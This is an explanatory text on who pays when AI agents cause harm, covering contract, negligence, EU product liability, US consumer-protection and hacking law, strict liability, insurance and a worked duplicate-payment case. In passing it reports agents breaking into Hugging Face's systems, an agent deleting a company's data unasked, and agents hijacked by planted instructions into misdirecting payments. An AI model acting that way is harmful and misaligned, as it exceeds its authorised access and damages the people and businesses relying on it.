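Compensation requires a legal rule that makes a person or company liable, and a defendant who can pay. Without such a rule, the injured party may have no claim against anyone, even if an investigator establishes exactly which agent made the error. The four main routes to compensation differ in what the claimant has to prove and who can be held liable.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who may have to pay | Main weakness |
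|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A promise, a breach and a resulting loss | The other party to the contract | Caps; outsiders usually have no claim |
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness and resulting harm | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | Often excludes purely financial losses |
| Product liability | A defect and the harm it caused | The manufacturer and some others in the supply chain | Often excludes business losses |
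| Consumer protection | An unfair or deceptive practice | Businesses that affect consumers | Sometimes only a regulator can enforce it |

### Contract and negligence

Breach of contract is often the simplest claim because the claimant does not have to show carelessness. If the vendor promised that every supplier would receive exactly what it was owed, a duplicate payment is a breach however well the vendor built its agent. If the vendor promised only to take reasonable care, the claimant has to show carelessness, much as in a negligence claim.

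A contract can divide a loss only between the companies that signed it. Its terms do not bind consumers or regulators, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

Outsiders can sue in negligence. California's general rule, as an analysis by the California Legislature summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

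B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose it costs 100 euros to confine an agent's access token to a test environment, and an unconfined token carries a 1% chance of destroying data worth 50,000 euros. The expected loss is 500 euros, so a company that skips the precaution is careless. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the formula shows why earlier accidents matter as evidence: they raise the estimate of P. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that conduct which passes as reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards harden.

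People harmed by agents face two problems when they sue for negligence. They have to identify the careless act, and the evidence is usually in the defendant's logs. Many legal systems also restrict claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage, such as the taxi fare a traveller pays because an agent deleted a rental booking. The claim in *Moffatt* succeeded because negligent misrepresentation is an exception for people who reasonably rely on a false statement.

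California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system itself. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer could therefore argue that the deployer gave the agent too much access.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent decided by itself to do what caused the loss. They can still argue that no careful developer would have expected an agent to do it, because negligence covers only foreseeable harm. The two arguments may be hard to tell apart. AB 316 also leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged, so it helps claimants most when a defendant has little defence beyond blaming the software.

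### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the care its maker took. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024) writes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that this includes AI systems and software that customers use online. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

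The manufacturer is liable first. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), so it cannot send an injured customer to the firm that wrote the code. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if the model was a defective component that made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A business that only uses someone else's agent is not liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies the agent and puts it into service can become its manufacturer.

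Suppose an agent that manages a family's heating switches off the boiler during a frost, and the pipes burst and ruin the floors. The family has to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after the sale.

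The family can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log, once it has shown that its claim is plausible. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. Several presumptions then help the family:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
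- Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Burst pipes are a typical result of heating that fails in a frost, so the family would probably benefit from the second presumption. The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions. For example, it might show that the family had instructed the agent to keep the boiler off all week. The family's own fault can also reduce its compensation. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a manufacturer that never kept a log may avoid the presumption for withholding one. The family would then have to argue that the malfunction was obvious or too complex to prove.

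Manufacturers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for agents that invent facts or follow planted instructions, because researchers have described both problems for years, but it could work for a new kind of failure. The rule on software updates matters more for agents that change often. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability towards the injured person.

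The directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only natural persons are entitled to compensation, and the damage must be death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The family could recover the cost of the floors and probably of a hotel during the repairs. If the agent had booked the wrong flight, the family would have lost only money and would have no claim under the directive. PocketOS would have no claim either, because it is a company and the agent deleted business data.

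### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped some of these claimants. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The directive would have covered fault-based claims, including those by companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It would not have created a new right to compensation for purely financial losses, so national law would still have decided which losses counted.

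In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, takes a similar view of the Act.

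The AI Act does not fully meet the demand, because it imposes duties and fines but gives injured people no general right to compensation. Breaching one of the Act's safety requirements could lead a court to presume a defect under the product directive, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover development and testing. An agent that causes damage during an internal test may fall outside the product directive, because its developer can argue that it had neither sold the agent nor put it into service.

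### Ferguson on consumer protection

In September 2026, two prominent statements on US law followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the first at a Reuters event on 25 September. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he holds that giving software the power to act does not make it responsible. In remarks quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR.

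The comparison does not fit a case like PocketOS, where nobody had requested the deletion. The FTC could still act, because the ban on unfair practices does not require intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Releasing an agent with poor safeguards might qualify.

It is less clear how far Ferguson would extend this to developers whose customers control the agent. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because others would be misusing it. As chair he later had the order set aside. The two positions are compatible if a developer answers for agents it runs itself but not for everything its customers do with agents they control, though most commercial agents fall between those cases.

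Injured people might also get no money from an FTC victory. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain refunds through its main power to seek injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds through other procedures, but they are slower or narrower. Many state consumer laws do let individuals sue.

### Ohm on intent in hacking law

Five days after Ferguson's speech, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified at a hearing listed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). He said that accounts of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access without authorisation, and no employee had intended the break-in.

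Lawyers disagree about how much this protects developers. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not pursue a charge under the current Act. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, replied that only the first company could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a developer knows what its agents can do. Kajunju's argument is a strong basis for alleging negligence or recklessness. It is weaker under the Act, because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the particular access unauthorised, so general knowledge that agents sometimes break into systems is not enough.

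Intent is easier to prove when a developer designs an agent to do the disputed act. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court provisionally ordered Perplexity to stop this, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. Baker McKenzie notes that the order is on hold during an appeal.

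LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting people harmed by an agent's cyberattack sue the agent's developer and deployer under the hacking law. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he also recommended strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. For other harms, he pointed to consumer protection and to state tort law, which covers negligence and product liability.

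### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if the company was careful, while under a fault rule it pays only if it was careless. The EU Product Liability Directive is close to strict liability but applies only if the product was defective.

The best economic argument for strict liability comes from a 1980 article by the economist Steven Shavell. Fault rules and strict liability can both make companies careful, but only strict liability makes them consider how often to carry out a risky activity. Suppose each job an agent does gains the vendor and its customer 2 euros in total, but costs outsiders 3 euros on average, even when everyone is careful. Under a fault rule, the careful vendor pays nothing towards those losses and keeps accepting jobs that do more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would have to charge 3 euros more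 per job, and the customer would decline.

Under strict liability, claimants also do not have to prove what a developer should have done differently inside a system that only the developer can examine. This argument is especially strong when the agent is built on a language model, because even its developer often cannot explain why it took a particular action.

Defenders of a fault rule can also use Shavell's reasoning to support their side. A company may bear the full cost of an agent's mistakes while outsiders get part of the agent's benefits for free. For example, an agent offered at no charge to find security flaws in other people's software might prevent millions of euros in losses and earn its developer nothing. If the developer had to pay for every program the agent crashed, it might withdraw a tool that does far more good than harm. A fault rule would let a careful developer keep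 offering it.

Strict liability also gives potential victims less reason to take precautions, unless courts reduce compensation for those who were careless. A business customer can restrict an agent's access and negotiate over the risk, but a hospital patient harmed when somebody else's agent shuts down a computer system can do neither. Ohm's narrower proposal is more persuasive than strict liability for every loss because it focuses on severe harm to people who usually had no say in how the agent was used.

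### Developer or deployer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a fault in the model, that is usually the developer, who has seen the model's test results and can correct the fault for every customer at once, while each deployer would have to discover it separately.

Deployers control other risks because they choose the job, the permissions and the point at which a person must approve an action. A developer cannot know that a particular company has left a powerful access token in an unrelated file. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that if a company were liable for its human writers and doctors but not for AI systems doing the same work, it would have an incentive to replace its staff to escape liability.

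Schneier discusses a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly, and it treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The ruling supports holding a company liable for what its system publishes, but it does not settle whether the developer or the deployer should be liable, because Google is both.

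Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This estimate counts every search as producing a summary, so the real number is probably lower, and only some of those errors would harm anyone.

Courts and legislators can hold more than one party liable. A US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a vendor of hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Senator Josh Hawley has announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This would make each side liable for what it controls, but recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which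 is harder to prove than negligence. The bill would help claimants most if it added to their existing claims instead of replacing them.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour, but neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after learning from experience. Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible would be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

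It is hard to decide who should pay for a loss when the user set the goal but the agent chose how to reach it. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives an example from the law firm Gamma Law in which a user tells an agent to reduce transaction costs, and the agent sends a payment through an intermediary, which gets the user into trouble with regulators.

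One reply to Matthias's argument is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting the exact result. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account knows the agent may make mistakes, and chooses the spending limit. This reply answers much of the argument when the general danger is known, but less of it when the failure is truly new.

Another reply separates compensation from blame. Strict liability has long made keepers of dangerous animals pay for injuries they could not have prevented. The same rule could compensate people for losses an agent causes, even if nobody is morally to blame. It would still leave what the philosopher John Danaher called a "retribution gap" in 2016. People want to punish somebody for a serious harm even when nobody deserves it, and they may pick a scapegoat, such as the clerk who approved 3,000 payments without time to read them.

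### Electronic persons

Legal personhood would close the gap by making the agent itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for the damage they caused. If each agent came with its own fund, an injured person could claim against that fund without working out which of five companies had made the mistake.

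More than 150 experts objected to legal personality for AI systems in a 2018 open letter, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that it was unnecessary. In a 2017 article, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability.

A legislature could prevent underfunding by requiring a larger fund or compulsory insurance, but it could impose either requirement on companies without making software a person. Compulsory motor insurance already works this way for cars. Personhood might have other uses, such as letting an agent hold property, but it adds little to compensation.

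### When several companies are liable

A right to compensation is worth little against a bankrupt company. Under the EU product directive, companies liable for the same damage can be "jointly and severally" liable, so the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a faulty agent causes 90,000 euros of damage to a house, and both its manufacturer and the model's developer are liable. The owner can collect the full amount from the developer, which can then seek a contribution from the manufacturer under national law. If the manufacturer has no money, the developer bears the loss.

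This rule spares the owner from having to prove each company's share, which current methods of tracing failures are too unreliable to establish. It can be harsh on a company that contributed little. The directive lets a small software company agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover the cost from it. Such an agreement does not affect the injured person's claim. If a hacker also contributed to the damage, the companies still owe the full amount.

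Many US states have restricted joint liability for negligence, so each defendant may owe only its own percentage of the loss. In those states, the injured person often bears a bankrupt defendant's share.

### Getting a payment back

When an agent misspends a consumer's money, a refund from the bank is faster than a lawsuit. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is generally liable for at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days may have no protection against later transfers.

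These limits may not apply to an agent that the consumer chose to use. If a consumer gives another person the means to use an account, Regulation E generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. A consumer who gives a login to an agent's provider could therefore bear the whole loss. Even if software does not count as a "person", a bank would argue that the consumer made the transfer personally, using the software as a tool, which would also leave the consumer without a refund.

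JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who entrust their credentials to an agent would bear the resulting losses, ActuIA reports. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky. The hardest case is an agent hijacked by instructions that a criminal has planted. Regulation E protects consumers from criminals who obtain access by fraud, but in this case the consumer willingly gave the agent access and the criminal only misled the agent.

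A signed mandate could put the consumer in a better position. If the agent has only a payment token limited to $200, the consumer has not handed over general access to the account. If the bank lets a $300 payment through, it has ignored a limit it agreed to check.

For credit cards, US law caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But use is authorised if the user had "apparent authority", and a shop or bank could argue that an agent with the card details had it. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or differed from what the shop agreed to deliver. If an agent orders shoes in size 39 instead of 42 and the shop sends size 39, the shop has delivered what it agreed to, so the buyer has to rely on the shop's returns policy or a claim against the agent's provider.

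Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Businesses depend much more on their contract with the bank.

### Insurance

Liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally liable, so an injured person who has no claim against the policyholder gets nothing from it. Coverage also depends on the type of policy. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, professional liability policies cover clients' financial losses from poor service, and crime policies cover certain thefts and fraudulent transfers. An agent's mistake could fall under any of these policies or under none.

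Older policies often do not mention AI, so insurers and policyholders can dispute whether they cover losses it causes. Insurers have started to remove that uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability, covering any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A vendor whose policy contains such wording would have to pay an indemnity for its agent's mistakes from its own assets.

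Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers claims arising from AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It would not pay for one wrong answer from a chatbot that was still 95% accurate, so a deployer could face a valid customer claim that its policy does not cover.

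Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a fault in one widely used model can cause losses at many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a large loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a faulty update would affect them all, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average number of claims per year is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. It can respond by limiting the total it will pay for any one model, so a vendor's cover may run out when many customers need it.

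A customer should therefore ask a vendor for the policy's exclusions and limits as well as a certificate that the policy exists.

### The 40 double payments

The wholesaler's best first step is to recover the money from the suppliers. Thirty-five return the duplicate payments, and the wholesaler can usually claim back the other five as payments made by mistake. If those five suppliers refuse or cannot pay, the wholesaler has lost 335 euros. If a clerk paid 30 euros an hour also spent ten minutes on each of the 40 suppliers, the loss rises by 200 euros to 535.

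| Route | Against whom | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of mistaken payments | The five suppliers | Good claim, if they can pay and did not really have a second debt to collect |
| Breach of contract | The vendor | Good claim for 535 euros, well below the cap of 6,000 |
| Negligence | The reading or matching agent's provider | Doubtful, because the loss is purely financial |
| Product liability in the EU | The agent's manufacturer | No claim: the wholesaler is a company and lost only money |
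| Consumer protection | The vendor | Probably no claim, because the wholesaler is a business |
| Payment law | The bank | No claim if the bank carried out valid instructions; a possible claim if it ignored a repeated identifier |
| The wholesaler's insurance | Its insurer | Probably nothing, because 535 euros is likely to be below the excess |

To win a claim for breach of contract, the wholesaler needs the bank statement, the delivery records and the vendor's promise that each supplier would receive exactly what it was owed. It does not have to show which agent made the error. The vendor's best defence is that the wholesaler supplied some files twice, since the contract excludes errors caused by the wholesaler's own data. The wholesaler can reply that recognising repeated invoices was part of the job. Both readings are plausible, so the contract should state expressly whether the job includes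 recognising repeated invoices.

If the vendor pays, it can try to recover the 535 euros from the provider of the reading or matching agent. That claim depends on the contract between them and on evidence of which agent failed. If the vendor is insolvent, the wholesaler cannot simply take over that claim and may be left with only the doubtful negligence claim.

The amount is too small to justify hiring a lawyer in any of these disputes. If the wholesaler has not yet paid the vendor's fee and the contract allows it to deduct its losses, it can pay 5,465 euros instead of 6,000 and leave the vendor to decide whether to object.
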